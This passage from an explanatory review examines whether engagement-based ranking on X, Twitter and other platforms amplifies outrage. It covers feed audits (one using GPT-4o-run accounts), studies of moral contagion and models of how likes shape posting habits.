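The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. In the Conversation article, the researchers say their evidence points to Democrats objecting more strongly to the posts they reply to. Epstein was more cautious with 404 Media. He said X might carry more right-wing content, or Democrats might engage more often with posts they disagree with, but he didn't want to speculate.

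The study measured values, not anger, although it is often described as showing that X promotes ragebait. A calm post urging people to respect the police may clash with a reader's values, and an abusive post may match them. Epstein also told 404 Media that the study was observational. It found that replies and mismatched posts go together, as one would expect from the formula, but it did not show that a person's replies made their feed worse. The paper's phrase "runaway feedback loops" describes what might happen over time, and observing that would require tracking the same people for much longer.

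The other audit did measure hostility, and it used no human participants. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 X accounts from US election day, 5 November 2024, to 28 November. GPT-4o, another language model, controlled each account and played one of 14 invented people, with an age, a home city, an education and political views based on US survey data. Each account chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. It then browsed both feeds every day, and for each post the model decided whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or move on.

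The researchers used software to label more than 200,000 views of posts. They counted a post as toxic if a standard classifier for abusive language gave it a high score, and as polarizing if it divided people into groups and set them against each other, for instance by blaming one of them. The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in For You than in Following.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
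|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |

Toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%, and polarizing ones from 14% to about 18.5%. The estimate for toxic posts is imprecise, with a plausible relative increase of 14% to 70%. The 80% increase for left-leaning accounts also needs care because it is relative to their own Following feeds. If they followed mostly polite accounts, a few toxic posts from strangers would produce a large percentage increase.

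These accounts never wrote a reply, but the left-leaning ones still saw more toxic posts and more right-leaning posts in For You, so their own angry replies did not cause the increase. X may have learned from the replies of real left-leaning users that people like them argue with the right. A simpler possibility is that X promoted right-leaning posts to everyone, as the nearly equal increases for the two groups suggest. This may also explain some of the difference between Democrats and Republicans that Epstein and colleagues found, because conservatives tend to stress the values of tradition and public safety.

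Morosini and colleagues concede that GPT-4o may not react to posts as people do, and its choices influenced what X showed next. They also told it to take some action at least once every five posts. The accounts were new, and the period was unusually political. But the researchers could change one fact about an account while keeping its behaviour the same. Changing the apparent age, gender or location did not shift the amplification in any consistent direction on average, though it did for some of the invented people.

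### Where the audits disagree

Some disagreements come from how researchers define the posts they count. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* argues that a useful measure must define its content and its baseline, and the audits differ on both. In a 2023 audit, Milli and colleagues found more out-group animosity in the ranked feeds of right-leaning participants. In a 2024 audit, Morosini and colleagues found no increase in toxic posts for right-leaning accounts, but polarizing posts increased by about a quarter for those accounts. A post can blame immigrants or bankers without using a word that an abuse classifier would catch. The two audits therefore agree that ranked feeds show more posts that set groups against each other. Overall, animosity rose from 8.5% to 11.6% of posts in the 2023 audit, an increase of 36%, and polarizing posts rose by 32% in the 2024 audit. These increases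 are similar partly by luck, since the definitions differ.

The audits also differ on how much politics people saw. Twitter's ranking hardly changed the number of political posts in February 2023, while X's ranking raised it by 14% in November 2024. The timing could explain this, since one audit took place in an ordinary month and the other during and after an election. The accounts could also explain it, since the AI-run ones started from X's suggestions, while real people had built up their follow lists over years. The ranking may also have changed between the audits. One audit at each date is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

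The rise in right-leaning posts may reflect an older tilt in the feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which studied Twitter before it became X, found that right-leaning accounts appeared in the engagement-ranked feed more often than expected from the accounts people followed, and left-leaning accounts less often. This finding is about political slant, not hostility, but the two can overlap. A left-leaning reader who sees more posts from the right will probably also see more insults aimed at their own side.

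The chronological baseline has changed too. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a strict list of the newest posts. The 2024 audits used the Following feed, which Morosini and colleagues describe as reverse-chronological. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports that X ranks the Following feed as well, favouring recent posts. If X already did so in 2024, and if that ranking also favoured posts that draw reactions, the audits would understate the effect of engagement ranking. The paper also reports that only 20% of the posts in For You came from followed accounts, down from the average of half that Twitter gave in 2023. A gap between the two feeds in 2024 may therefore come more from strangers' posts, and less from the order of posts from followed accounts.

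None of these audits covers X as it is now. Two came out in the summer of 2026, but their data are from autumn 2024, and X replaced its ranking model in January 2026. Someone would have to repeat the audits to test Bier's claim that X has since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

All the figures so far are shares of a feed, but the number of hostile posts people see also depends on how long they scroll. Twitter's experiments found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform for longer, so someone who switched to it would have seen more hostile posts than you would expect from the shares alone. In the example above, a session of 30 posts contained 3.5 hostile ones in the ranked feed and 2.6 in the chronological feed. If the ranked session ran to 36 posts, it would contain 4.2.

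### TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram

Comparable measurements of anger or hostility on other platforms are hard to find because audits there have mostly studied other things. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), for example, concerns which party's content TikTok recommended. A feed can lean towards one party without being angry, so this result neither supports nor contradicts the findings on X.

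Milli and colleagues note that studies of YouTube found people often reached extreme channels through links from other sites or through channels they had already subscribed to. These findings differ from the best-known earlier claim, that recommendations led people step by step to extreme videos. The studies counted visits to extreme channels and did not measure the emotion in the recommended videos, but they are still a reason not to blame a ranking for everything its users watch.

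Facebook's own experiments with the angry reaction compared one set of ranking weights with another, so they cannot show how either ranking compares with a chronological feed.

The effect may also differ between platforms because they rank posts differently. X's ranking leaned heavily on replies, where people argue. According to a 2021 press report cited by Milli and colleagues, TikTok's ranking predicted how long a person would watch a video, as well as whether they would like it or comment. People can keep watching a video because it is infuriating, but also because it is funny or useful. How much anger such a ranking adds would depend on which videos people watch to the end.

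## Is the spread of outrage caused by the algorithm or by human attention to the negative?

Audits found more hostile posts in the ranked feeds of Twitter and X than in the chronological ones, but the ranking was trained on people's own reactions. People may respond to negative and morally charged posts wherever they see them, in which case the ranking only reflects their choices. Or the ranking may greatly amplify the effects of a modest human tendency. Good evidence supports both explanations, and they are compatible because ranking multiplies any difference in how people react to posts.

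### Counting moral and emotional words

The best-known evidence for a human tendency to spread outrage comes from *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017), which analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. The study classed a word as moral-emotional if it appeared on both an established list of moral words and an established list of emotional words, as "hate" does. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change, after adjusting for factors such as the author's number of followers. At the average of 20%, a tweet that would otherwise get ten retweets would get twelve with one such word and about fourteen with two.

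Moral-emotional words include words of praise and compassion as well as outrage. Tweets about same-sex marriage got nearly twice as many retweets for each positive moral-emotional word and 13% fewer for each negative one. On climate change, only negative words were associated with more retweets. Anger was associated with more retweets on climate change but fewer on same-sex marriage, and sadness with fewer on all three topics. So these tweets don't support a general rule that people prefer to share the negative.

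Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that this method could support even the narrower conclusion. They reproduced the original results from the original data, then ran the same analysis on six other sets of tweets about subjects including COVID-19, the #MeToo movement and Brexit. Moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets in two of the six. Only those two sets had the information needed to repeat the original adjustments, and the association remained in one of them after adjustment.

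Burton and colleagues then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that people share tweets containing the letters X, Y and Z. Tweets with more of these letters got more retweets in four of the six sets, and in five the letters predicted retweets better than moral-emotional words alone did. In a large, noisy collection of tweets, many quantities will correlate with sharing even if they don't influence it. Researchers also have to choose which influences to adjust for and whether to drop the few most popular tweets, and Burton and colleagues showed that some of these choices changed the effect of moral-emotional words from positive to negative.

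A later meta-analysis answers part of this criticism. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages. On average, each moral-emotional word was associated with 12% more shares, with a plausible range of 6% to 19%. (The replication catalogue FORRT, in its entry *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, quotes 13% from the paper's abstract.) The paper also repeated the 2017 study on 849,266 new messages, using a plan registered in advance to limit selective analysis, and found an increase of 15%. The correlation therefore seems real on average, though it is smaller than first estimated and unreliable for any one topic.

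The size of the moral contagion effect depends heavily on how researchers identify moral language. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a research note on unfinished work, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the nine sets of tweets from the 2017 and 2021 studies, replacing the word lists with a small language model that judged whether each tweet was moral. Moral tweets got significantly more retweets in seven of the nine sets, often two or three times as many. But in a test, the model agreed with human judges on 72% of tweets, compared with 68% to 70% for the word lists. Because such a small gain in accuracy changed the estimate so much, it is hard to trust the exact size of either one. The two methods may also measure different things, since a word list counts words while the model judges the whole tweet.

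*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral-emotional wording spread widely on Chinese social media when people blamed an individual, but that the effect weakened or reversed when the subject was a failure of governance. Unverified users gained the most from emotional language and official accounts gained little, which suggests that studies of politicians or institutions may understate what ordinary people could gain from it.

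In *Out-group Animosity Drives Engagement on Social Media* (2021), Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. The odds of a post being shared were 67% higher for each word that referred to the other political side, a much stronger association than they found for moral-emotional words. Professionals wrote these posts, but mostly ordinary users shared them.

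### Why share counts cannot separate the causes

The number of shares a post receives depends on how many people see it and what proportion of them share it. Suppose 1,000 people see a plain post and 2% share it, giving it 20 shares, while an angry post gets 30. If the angry post also reached 1,000 people, 3% of them shared it, and human preference made the difference. If the platform instead showed it to 1,500 people and the usual 2% shared it, the ranking made the difference.

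Word-counting studies generally record how often each post was shared but not how many people saw it. Burton and colleagues warn that platforms' proprietary algorithms can confound such data. The COVID-19 tweets they analyzed, for example, date from years after Twitter introduced its ranked feed, so a link between emotion and retweets could come from readers, the ranking, or both.

View counts would help separate the algorithm's effect from that of human attention to the negative, but they wouldn't be enough. Ranking also affects who sees a post, favoring people who are likely to react. If 4% of an angry post's viewers reply to it, perhaps only 1% of a random sample of users would. Views also depend on earlier reactions, so the view count includes part of the human effect. To separate the causes, researchers need readers randomly assigned to see one message or another, or a platform that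 does not rank by engagement.

### People's choices without a ranking

The website Upworthy used to test several headlines for the same story on its visitors. Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 variations from these tests in *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (2023). For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, so no ranking could have given the negative ones an advantage.

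This is the clearest evidence that people's own attention favours the negative, but the effect is small. If 1.5% of visitors clicked on a headline, one more negative word would raise the figure to a little over 1.53%. Clicks are also private, so someone may open a grim story out of curiosity without wanting to share it. And a headline can be negative without expressing moral outrage.

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, compared sharing on platforms with and without engagement-based ranking. They collected nearly 11 million posts that linked to news sites, mostly from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, LinkedIn and Mastodon. They scored each site's quality by combining ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared each post with others by the same person, so differences between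 people in follower numbers or writing skill could not explain the results.

On all seven platforms, people's links to lower-quality news received more likes and reshares than their links to higher-quality news. With the platforms pooled, posts linking to the worst sites got about 7% more engagement than the same person's posts linking to the best. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. If engagement-based ranking were the main cause, the pattern should have been weakest there.

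A site's quality does not show how much outrage its stories provoke, though, since a reliable newspaper can publish an infuriating story. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that a taste for novel, negative or moralizing content might explain the result, but they did not measure any of these. Much of the gap came from unusually low engagement with popular, high-quality outlets such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and less of it from high engagement with the worst sites. Mastodon and X also differ in their users as well as their feeds, so comparing them cannot show what X's users would do without a ranked feed.

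The same study found no general preference for one political side. News did better on platforms where most news shared its political leaning, whether conservative or liberal. A reader who moved to a platform full of like-minded people might therefore see hardly any posts from opponents but plenty attacking them.

### A simulated network

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested whether a social network would go wrong even without the ranking that people usually blame. They simulated a network of 500 users and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, decide what each one did. The users' ages, incomes, religions and political views came from a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps the program picked a user, who could post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone.

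Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of follows, by the study's measure, stayed within the user's own party. The most popular tenth of users had 75% to 80% of all followers. Strongly partisan users also had slightly more followers and reposts, but the correlations were weak (0.11 and 0.09) and almost disappeared in one of the five runs.

This basic network, which Larooij and Törnberg describe as free of recommendation algorithms, used a simple form of engagement-based ranking for half of each feed. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from followed accounts and five from strangers, and the program favoured strangers' posts that had already received many reposts. The fairer test is a version that showed the strangers' posts newest first.

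In that version, attention was spread much more evenly. The most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. But people followed their own side as much as before, and the link between being extreme and being influential became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are ordinary. In their explanation, reposts alone can keep the process going, because people repost what moves them, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the accounts that provoke strong feelings gain followers.

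They tested five other changes. Reversing the preference for popular posts reduced inequality but did not change partisans' advantage. Showing more posts from the other side had little effect, as did hiding users' biographies. Hiding follower and repost counts barely changed the three problems, though the simulated users reposted and followed more. Only favouring posts that showed empathy or reasoning substantially weakened the link between partisanship and influence, but it also concentrated attention on fewer posts.

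The simulation measured who gained followers and reposts, not whether posts became angrier. Its results also depend on language models being reasonable substitutes for people. Larooij and Törnberg call the models black boxes that may carry social biases and make things up, and they say their results should be a starting point for research. A model assigned the role of a committed Republican may reproduce a stereotype from its training text, some of which describes how partisans behave online. The simulated polarization would then come from those descriptions. The researchers obtained similar patterns with two other language models, but models trained on similar text could share the same stereotype.

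*Can We Fix Social Media?* offers a plausible mechanism but only weak evidence of how strong it is among people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) treats simulations more modestly, as a way to compare possible changes cheaply before researchers test them on real users.

### The case against the algorithm

In 2023 William Brady, Joshua Jackson, Björn Lindström and Molly Crockett proposed an explanation that starts from the same human tendencies but gives ranking a much larger role. People learn from each other selectively, paying special attention to information that is prestigious, comes from their in-group, or is moral or emotional, which the researchers call PRIME information.

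Noticing people who break moral rules is useful in a small community. In The Conversation's *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other*, Brady explains that this helps the group penalize them and keep cooperating. In such a community, it is also sensible to learn from successful people and to learn the norms of one's own group.

According to the PRIME account, ranking separates these habits from their benefits. Platforms want engagement, and PRIME information draws it, so the feed fills up with PRIME information whether or not it is useful. A moral violation that would once have been rare and important news becomes one of dozens in an evening. Prestige becomes a poor guide because people can fake it. Kellogg Insight's *Socialized by Social Media* explains that readers who keep seeing extreme opinions with many likes may also decide that those opinions are common. The four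 researchers call this mismatch "functional misalignment" because social learning helps people cooperate and solve problems, while the ranking is meant to increase engagement.

The best argument for blaming ranking is that changing the ranking changes the feed, even though human nature stays the same. When Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content. Milli and colleagues found that posts in Twitter's ranked feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger than those in a chronological feed for the same people at the same moment. Human attention alone cannot explain that gap, because the same person would have brought the same attention to either feed.

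The PRIME account is a framework that combines existing findings, so its general claim is less certain than those findings. It depends on people being drawn to moral and emotional posts, since ranking cannot exploit a tendency that people lack. Those who emphasize human attention can also accept that ranking can exploit it. The two sides disagree about how much of the problem would remain if platforms stopped ranking by engagement.

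### How the causes multiply

Suppose a platform shows a calm post and an angry post to 1,000 people each, and 2% react to the calm one and 4% to the angry one. If the platform shows neither post again, the calm one gets 20 reactions and the angry one 40.

Now suppose that each reaction leads the feed to show a post 20 more times. The angry post's 40 reactions bring 800 more showings, which bring 32 more reactions, then 640 more showings, and so on. Each round is four-fifths the size of the one before, so the post ends up with 5,000 showings and 200 reactions in total. For the calm post, each round is only two-fifths the size of the one before, and the totals are about 1,667 showings and 33 reactions. The angry post therefore gets about six times as many reactions, although people were only twice as likely to react to it.

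The total can be calculated directly, where *r* is the proportion of viewers who react and *s* is the number of showings that each reaction buys:

total reactions = 1,000 × r ÷ (1 − r × s)

| Showings bought by each reaction | Calm post (2% react) | Angry post (4% react) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 reactions | 40 reactions | 2.0 |
| 10 | 25 | 67 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 33 | 200 | 6 |
| 24 | 38 | 1,000 | 26 |
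| 25 | 40 | no limit | – |

At 25 showings per reaction, the angry post never stops spreading, because every 1,000 showings produce 40 reactions, which lead to another 1,000 showings. The calm post still stops at 40 reactions. Near this threshold, a small change to the ranking greatly changes how far the angry post spreads but barely affects the calm one.

The shares of the gap caused by the ranking and by human attention do not add up to 100%. At 20 showings per reaction, the angry post is 167 reactions ahead. Turning off the extra showings would cut its lead to 20, which removes 88% of the gap. Making people react equally to both posts would remove all of it. The ranking can therefore account for most of the gap and human attention for all of it, because the two figures measure the effects of different changes.

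The example depends on several assumptions. It treats the reaction rate as constant, although a post may reach its keenest readers first and interest later ones less. It ignores competition for places in the feed, and it leaves out blocks and reports, which an angry post would probably attract more of. It also assumes that reactions directly increase how often a post is shown, whereas real rankings predict how each reader will respond, and past reactions influence that prediction in complicated ways. Every post also eventually runs out of new readers, and the code X published in 2025 dropped posts from the feed after 48 hours.

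The data that Mosleh and colleagues collected from X, the only platform where they could count views, provide a rough check on the size of the effect. People's links to lower-quality news received more views and more engagement, but the association with views was only a fifth as strong, so greater viewership evidently explains only part of the difference in engagement. In the example, by contrast, most of the angry post's advantage comes from views, since it gets three times as many showings as the calm post and only twice the reactions per showing.

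If the formula held and the two measures were on the same scale, a ratio of one-fifth would mean that *r* × *s* was about 0.2, and the loop would enlarge a small difference in reaction rates by about a quarter, far less than in the example. This is a loose estimate because the researchers standardized both measures, and it covers links to news, not angry posts in general. Mosleh and colleagues also mention that X may have limited the reach of low-quality links, or that the people who reshared them may have had few followers.

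Reactions can lead to more showings even on a chronological feed, because a repost passes the post to the reposter's followers. Suppose one reaction in ten is a repost and 100 people see each repost. Each reaction then leads to ten more showings on average without ranking, and the twofold difference in the example grows to 2.7-fold. If ranking adds another ten showings per reaction, the difference becomes sixfold. Switching to a chronological feed would remove the increase due to ranking but not the increase due to reposts, which may partly explain why Mastodon's users still engaged more with low-quality news.

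## How do likes and shares teach people what to post?

Ranking can turn a small difference in how readers react to two posts into a large difference in likes. Users see how many likes their posts get and may adjust what they write next. Versions of psychologists' standard model of this kind of learning fit data on posting frequency fairly well. Fewer studies have tested whether the model also describes what people choose to write.

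### A simple model of learning from likes

The simplest model of reward learning consists of an updating rule and a choice rule. Under the updating rule, a person expects some reward V from an action, takes the action and receives a reward R. The expectation then moves part of the way towards what happened:

new V = V + a × (R − V)

Psychologists call R − V the reward prediction error, and it is positive when an action earns more than the person expected. The learning rate *a* sets how far the expectation moves toward the latest reward. If *a* is 0, the person never learns, and if it is 1, they expect the same reward they got last time.

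Under the choice rule, the person takes the action with the higher expected reward more often, but not every time. For two actions, A and B, researchers often use a logistic formula:

chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (V of A − V of B)))

The choice sensitivity *b* sets how strongly the difference in expected reward affects the choice. If the two expected rewards are equal, the chance of choosing either option is 50%.

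Suppose Maria, who complained about her bus stop, expects 5 likes for either a plain notice about the buses or a sarcastic complaint. She then writes five sarcastic complaints, and each gets 20 likes. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1 and a choice sensitivity of 0.2.

| Complaint | Likes expected beforehand | Likes received | Likes expected afterwards | Chance that her next post is a complaint |
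|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 20 | 6.5 | 57% |
| 2 | 6.5 | 20 | 7.9 | 64% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 20 | 9.1 | 69% |
| 4 | 9.1 | 20 | 10.2 | 74% |
| 5 | 10.2 | 20 | 11.1 | 77% |

The two parameters are illustrative, and other values would make Maria learn faster or slower. With these values, the chance levels off at about 95% because she eventually expects the 20 likes she gets and is no longer surprised.

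In the model, ranking changes R, the number of likes a post earns, but not the rule Maria learns by. If her complaints earned only 8 likes each on a chronological feed, five of them would raise her expectation from 5 to 6.2 and the chance of another complaint to 56%. A single lucky post can also affect her expectation more than steady success. If she valued every like equally, one complaint with 200 likes would raise her expectation from 5 to 24.5 and the chance of another to 98%.

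### How often people post

The best-known test of reward learning on real platforms examined the timing of posts. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) compared posting to a rat pressing a lever for food. Rats press faster when food has been plentiful, because they miss out on more food with each pause. The researchers predicted that people would likewise post again sooner when they had been getting more likes.

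In their model, people balance the effort of posting against the likes they miss by waiting. Posting takes more effort when posts are close together. Missed likes add up as the gap between posts grows, and they add up faster for people who usually get many likes. For illustration, suppose the effort is C ÷ t and the loss from waiting is r × t, where *t* is the gap in days, *r* is the average number of likes per day, and *C* sets how much effort posting takes. The total is lowest when t = √(C ÷ r). If C is 36, someone who gets 4 likes a day should post every three days, and someone who gets 9 should post every two.

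Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half were Instagram users, who averaged 418 posts each. Some Instagram users buy likes or post for money, so the researchers added people who shared pictures on three forums where this is less likely, about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. The learning model described about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a steady average rate. Instagram users waited about 18% (roughly eight hours) less between posts when their average reward was high than when it was low. The reductions on the forums were 8%, 16% and 18%.

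When the researchers sorted users into four groups by how they learned, one group hardly responded to likes. Instagram users with many followers also seemed to value each additional like less.

The model has only one action, so it can explain when people post but not what they post. It leaves out Maria's choice between a notice and a complaint. Timing could still change what appears in a feed. Suppose half the posts in a network are hostile, and ranking begins to reward the people who write them enough to shorten the gaps between their posts by 18%. Those people would post about 22% more often, and the hostile share would rise from 50% to 55% without anyone changing their style.

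Experiments have tested whether likes cause the change in timing. Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. The participants believed the likes came from other users, but the researchers drew the number for each post at random, from 0 to 9 in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013), though not by a wide margin for such a small study.

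A later experiment did not find the same effect. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (2024), da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, including Lindström, gave 92 adolescents and 102 adults 14 minutes to post memes. Each post earned 28 to 34 likes in one condition and 6 to 18 in the other. The drop in likes worsened the adolescents' mood more than the adults', but the researchers reported no difference in posting speed between the conditions. The memes, session length and numbers of likes differed from the earlier experiment, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the experimental evidence that likes make people post sooner comes mainly from one small study.

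Da Silva Pinho and colleagues fitted Lindström's model to the Instagram histories of 7,718 adolescents and 8,895 adults in their thirties. The average learning rate was 44% higher among adolescents, but individuals varied so much that the effect was only 0.08 SD. An adolescent picked at random would have a higher learning rate than a random adult only about 52% of the time. Adolescents also received more likes, an average of 207 per post compared with 97 for adults. The researchers suggest that adults might respond less because their followers represent less of their social world. A higher learning rate also means that adolescents should lose interest sooner when they stop getting likes.

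### Other reasons why likes and posting rise together

Likes and posting can rise together without anyone learning from likes:

- Audience growth. If Maria's followers double, she gets more likes for the same posts. She may also post more because she has more people to talk to.
- Topic trends. During a bus strike, complaints about buses earn more likes than usual and more people write them. They may be responding to the strike, and would have written the same posts without any likes.
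- Having more to say. Someone who has just taken up gardening may post more pictures, and better ones, than they did before.
- Visibility. A platform may show frequent posters to more people, in which case posting more brings the likes.

Lindström and colleagues addressed some of these problems. They predicted the gap before a user's next post better when they included past likes than when they used earlier gaps alone. This relationship, called Granger causality, shows that likes help to forecast posting, not that they cause it. The researchers checked that their test did not find this relationship in simulated users for whom likes and posting were unrelated. That check does not rule out the influence of a strike or a new hobby, which would affect both. They also adjusted for the weekday and for how many posts a person had already made, which should remove part of the effect of a steadily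 growing audience but not of a sudden jump in followers.

Random assignment deals with all four explanations, because the researchers decide who gets the likes. Its weakness is that sessions last minutes and involve strangers, while people build an audience over years.

### Habit among frequent posters

Frequent posters supply much of what others see, so it matters whether they learn from likes the way occasional posters do. Anderson and Wood's *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior* (2023) compared how the posting rates of habitual and non-habitual users varied with the reactions and comments they received. Frequent and infrequent users responded differently to these rewards, according to Wachtel's summary for the University of Southern California, *Social media's addictive loop compels users to share mindlessly*.

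Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, combined habit and reward learning. In their model, the time until a person's next post depends partly on recent likes and partly on how long they have recently waited between posts, regardless of likes. The researchers fitted seven models to 684,943 posts by 2,696 Twitter users, found through a University of Pennsylvania website that offers well-being surveys. A model with both habit and reward learning fitted best, and better than Lindström's. Reward learning was clearly present, since people tended to post again sooner after a post that did better than their recent ones.

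Frequent posters relied more on habit, although the relationship was weak. The researchers found no evidence that they had a lower overall reward learning rate, but in a version of the model that treats good and bad surprises separately, frequent posters adjusted less to getting fewer likes than expected. If that is right, a disappointing response would do little to slow the people who post most. Older people and men also relied slightly more on habit than younger people and women.

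Timing may account for some of this. Turner and colleagues merged posts made within five minutes of each other, because five minutes is too short for a post to collect many likes. But likes can keep arriving for hours, so someone who posts every half hour often cannot know how the last post did before writing the next.

Habits also depend on familiar surroundings. Anderson and Wood (2021) studied a 2008 change to Facebook's design and found that it hindered posting only among frequent, habitual users. A reward-learning model would not predict this unless the redesign had also changed the likes those users received.

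Habit could make the loop slower to reverse. If likes teach someone a sarcastic style and repetition makes it automatic, the style could outlast the likes. Turner and colleagues cannot test this with their model because it treats all posts as the same action. They acknowledge that people may see posts with different content as separate actions, each with its own rewards, as Maria does in the example.

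### What feedback does to the next post

Apart from research on moral outrage, the evidence that feedback changes what ordinary people post comes mainly from Reddit. *The Language of Approval* summarizes a study by Charlotte Lambert and colleagues, which found that Reddit users who received positive feedback had fewer posts removed and earned more approval later. This is close to what the simple model predicts for Maria, except that Reddit's users appear to have learned to write posts that suited their communities.

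The same paper cites research by Gurjar and colleagues on people whose posts suddenly went viral. Afterwards, they posted more often, and their new posts were more like the viral one. Reward learning would produce this pattern, but a viral post can also bring in followers who want more of the same, so people may be responding to a new audience as well as to the likes. The two explanations are hard to separate outside a laboratory.

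What people learn to post depends on what their readers reward. *The Language of Approval* analyses 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities, comparing posts made at similar times by users with similar histories. Posts that invited a general discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help. Clear writing also raised the odds, by about 40% for each standard deviation of readability, while toxic language made positive feedback about 5% less likely. Someone who learned from Reddit's votes would have a stronger incentive to write clearly than to be civil. These estimates assume that no unmeasured difference between the posts, such as how interesting the subject was, affected both the wording and the votes.

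People seem to learn less reliably from disapproval than from approval. Lindström and colleagues cite a study in which people whose posts received negative evaluations then wrote worse posts, although the simple model predicts that they would stop posting whatever drew the disapproval. Some of them may have wanted a hostile response. For those people the response would be a reward, and the model makes the wrong prediction if researchers treat it as a punishment.

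### Rewards for accurate and inaccurate sharing

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, tested whether people would keep a pattern of sharing after the reward for it stopped. They showed 601 people 80 news headlines and asked whether they would share each one. One group won five points whenever they shared a true headline or declined to share a false one. Another group won points for the reverse, and a control group won nothing. The researchers then told everyone that they had enough points to enter a draw for $20, and asked them to judge 16 new headlines, without points, as they normally would on Facebook.

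| Group | True headlines shared in training | False headlines shared in training | True headlines shared afterwards | False headlines shared afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accurate sharing | 72% | 26% | 66% | 24% |
| Rewarded for inaccurate sharing | 48% | 43% | 54% | 33% |
| No reward | 45% | 19% | 43% | 24% |

The rewards changed what people shared, and part of the change lasted after the rewards stopped. Compared with the control group, people who had been rewarded for accuracy still shared far more true headlines but just as many false ones.

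The group rewarded for inaccuracy kept less of what it had learned. During training, its members shared true and false headlines almost equally. Once the points stopped, they again favored true headlines, by 21 percentage points, close to the control group's 19. But they still shared more of everything, including more false headlines than the control group. People in all three groups rated sharing truthful information as very important, about 6.5 on a scale of 1 to 7. It may be easier to reward people for something they already value than to train them out of it.

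Ceylan and colleagues conclude that the rewards built habits, because people's sharing changed while their stated goals did not. The points may instead have taught people which headlines were true. But the group rewarded for inaccuracy received the same information from its points, so it should also have become better at telling true headlines from false ones, and its later choices show little sign of that. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and kept doing it. The test came straight after the training, so it does not show whether the pattern would have lasted until the next day.

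Clearer Thinking, an organization that checks psychology research, criticized the paper in Transparent Replications' *Report #12* (2025). Its reviewers focused on a different experiment in the paper and found serious problems, including conclusions that the statistics did not support and a lack of quality checks on participants. They looked at the headline-training experiment more briefly and found smaller errors, including published effect sizes that did not match the analysis code. The control group had also shared 43% of true headlines afterwards, not 40% as the paper states. The reviewers said that these errors did not change the overall pattern. They did not repeat any of the experiments. Ceylan and her co-authors rejected most of the criticisms and said that they had replicated their findings many times.

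The reviewers' doubts are more serious for the paper's claims about existing habits. Ceylan and colleagues reported that, in a survey of 200 people, the 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 37% of the false headlines shared. But Transparent Replications pointed out that people who answered at random would tend to score high on the habit questions and share true and false headlines alike, which would make habitual sharers look careless.

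Even if the training result is sound, points differ from likes. Participants won points by a fixed rule, seconds after each choice, while likes arrive slowly and depend on who happens to see a post. Participants also chose whether to share other people's headlines and did not have to write anything. The experiment shows that rewards can shape sharing under favourable conditions, but it does not estimate how strongly ordinary likes do so.

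## Do people learn to express more outrage because it is rewarded?

People probably do learn to express more outrage when others reward it, but the best estimate of the effect is small. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, followed 7,331 Twitter users. When the likes and shares for one day's outraged tweets doubled, people expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. In two experiments by the same researchers, people learned within 30 choices to pick the kind of tweet that earned more likes. Later studies of hostile posts on other platforms have had mixed results.

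### Software that recognises outrage

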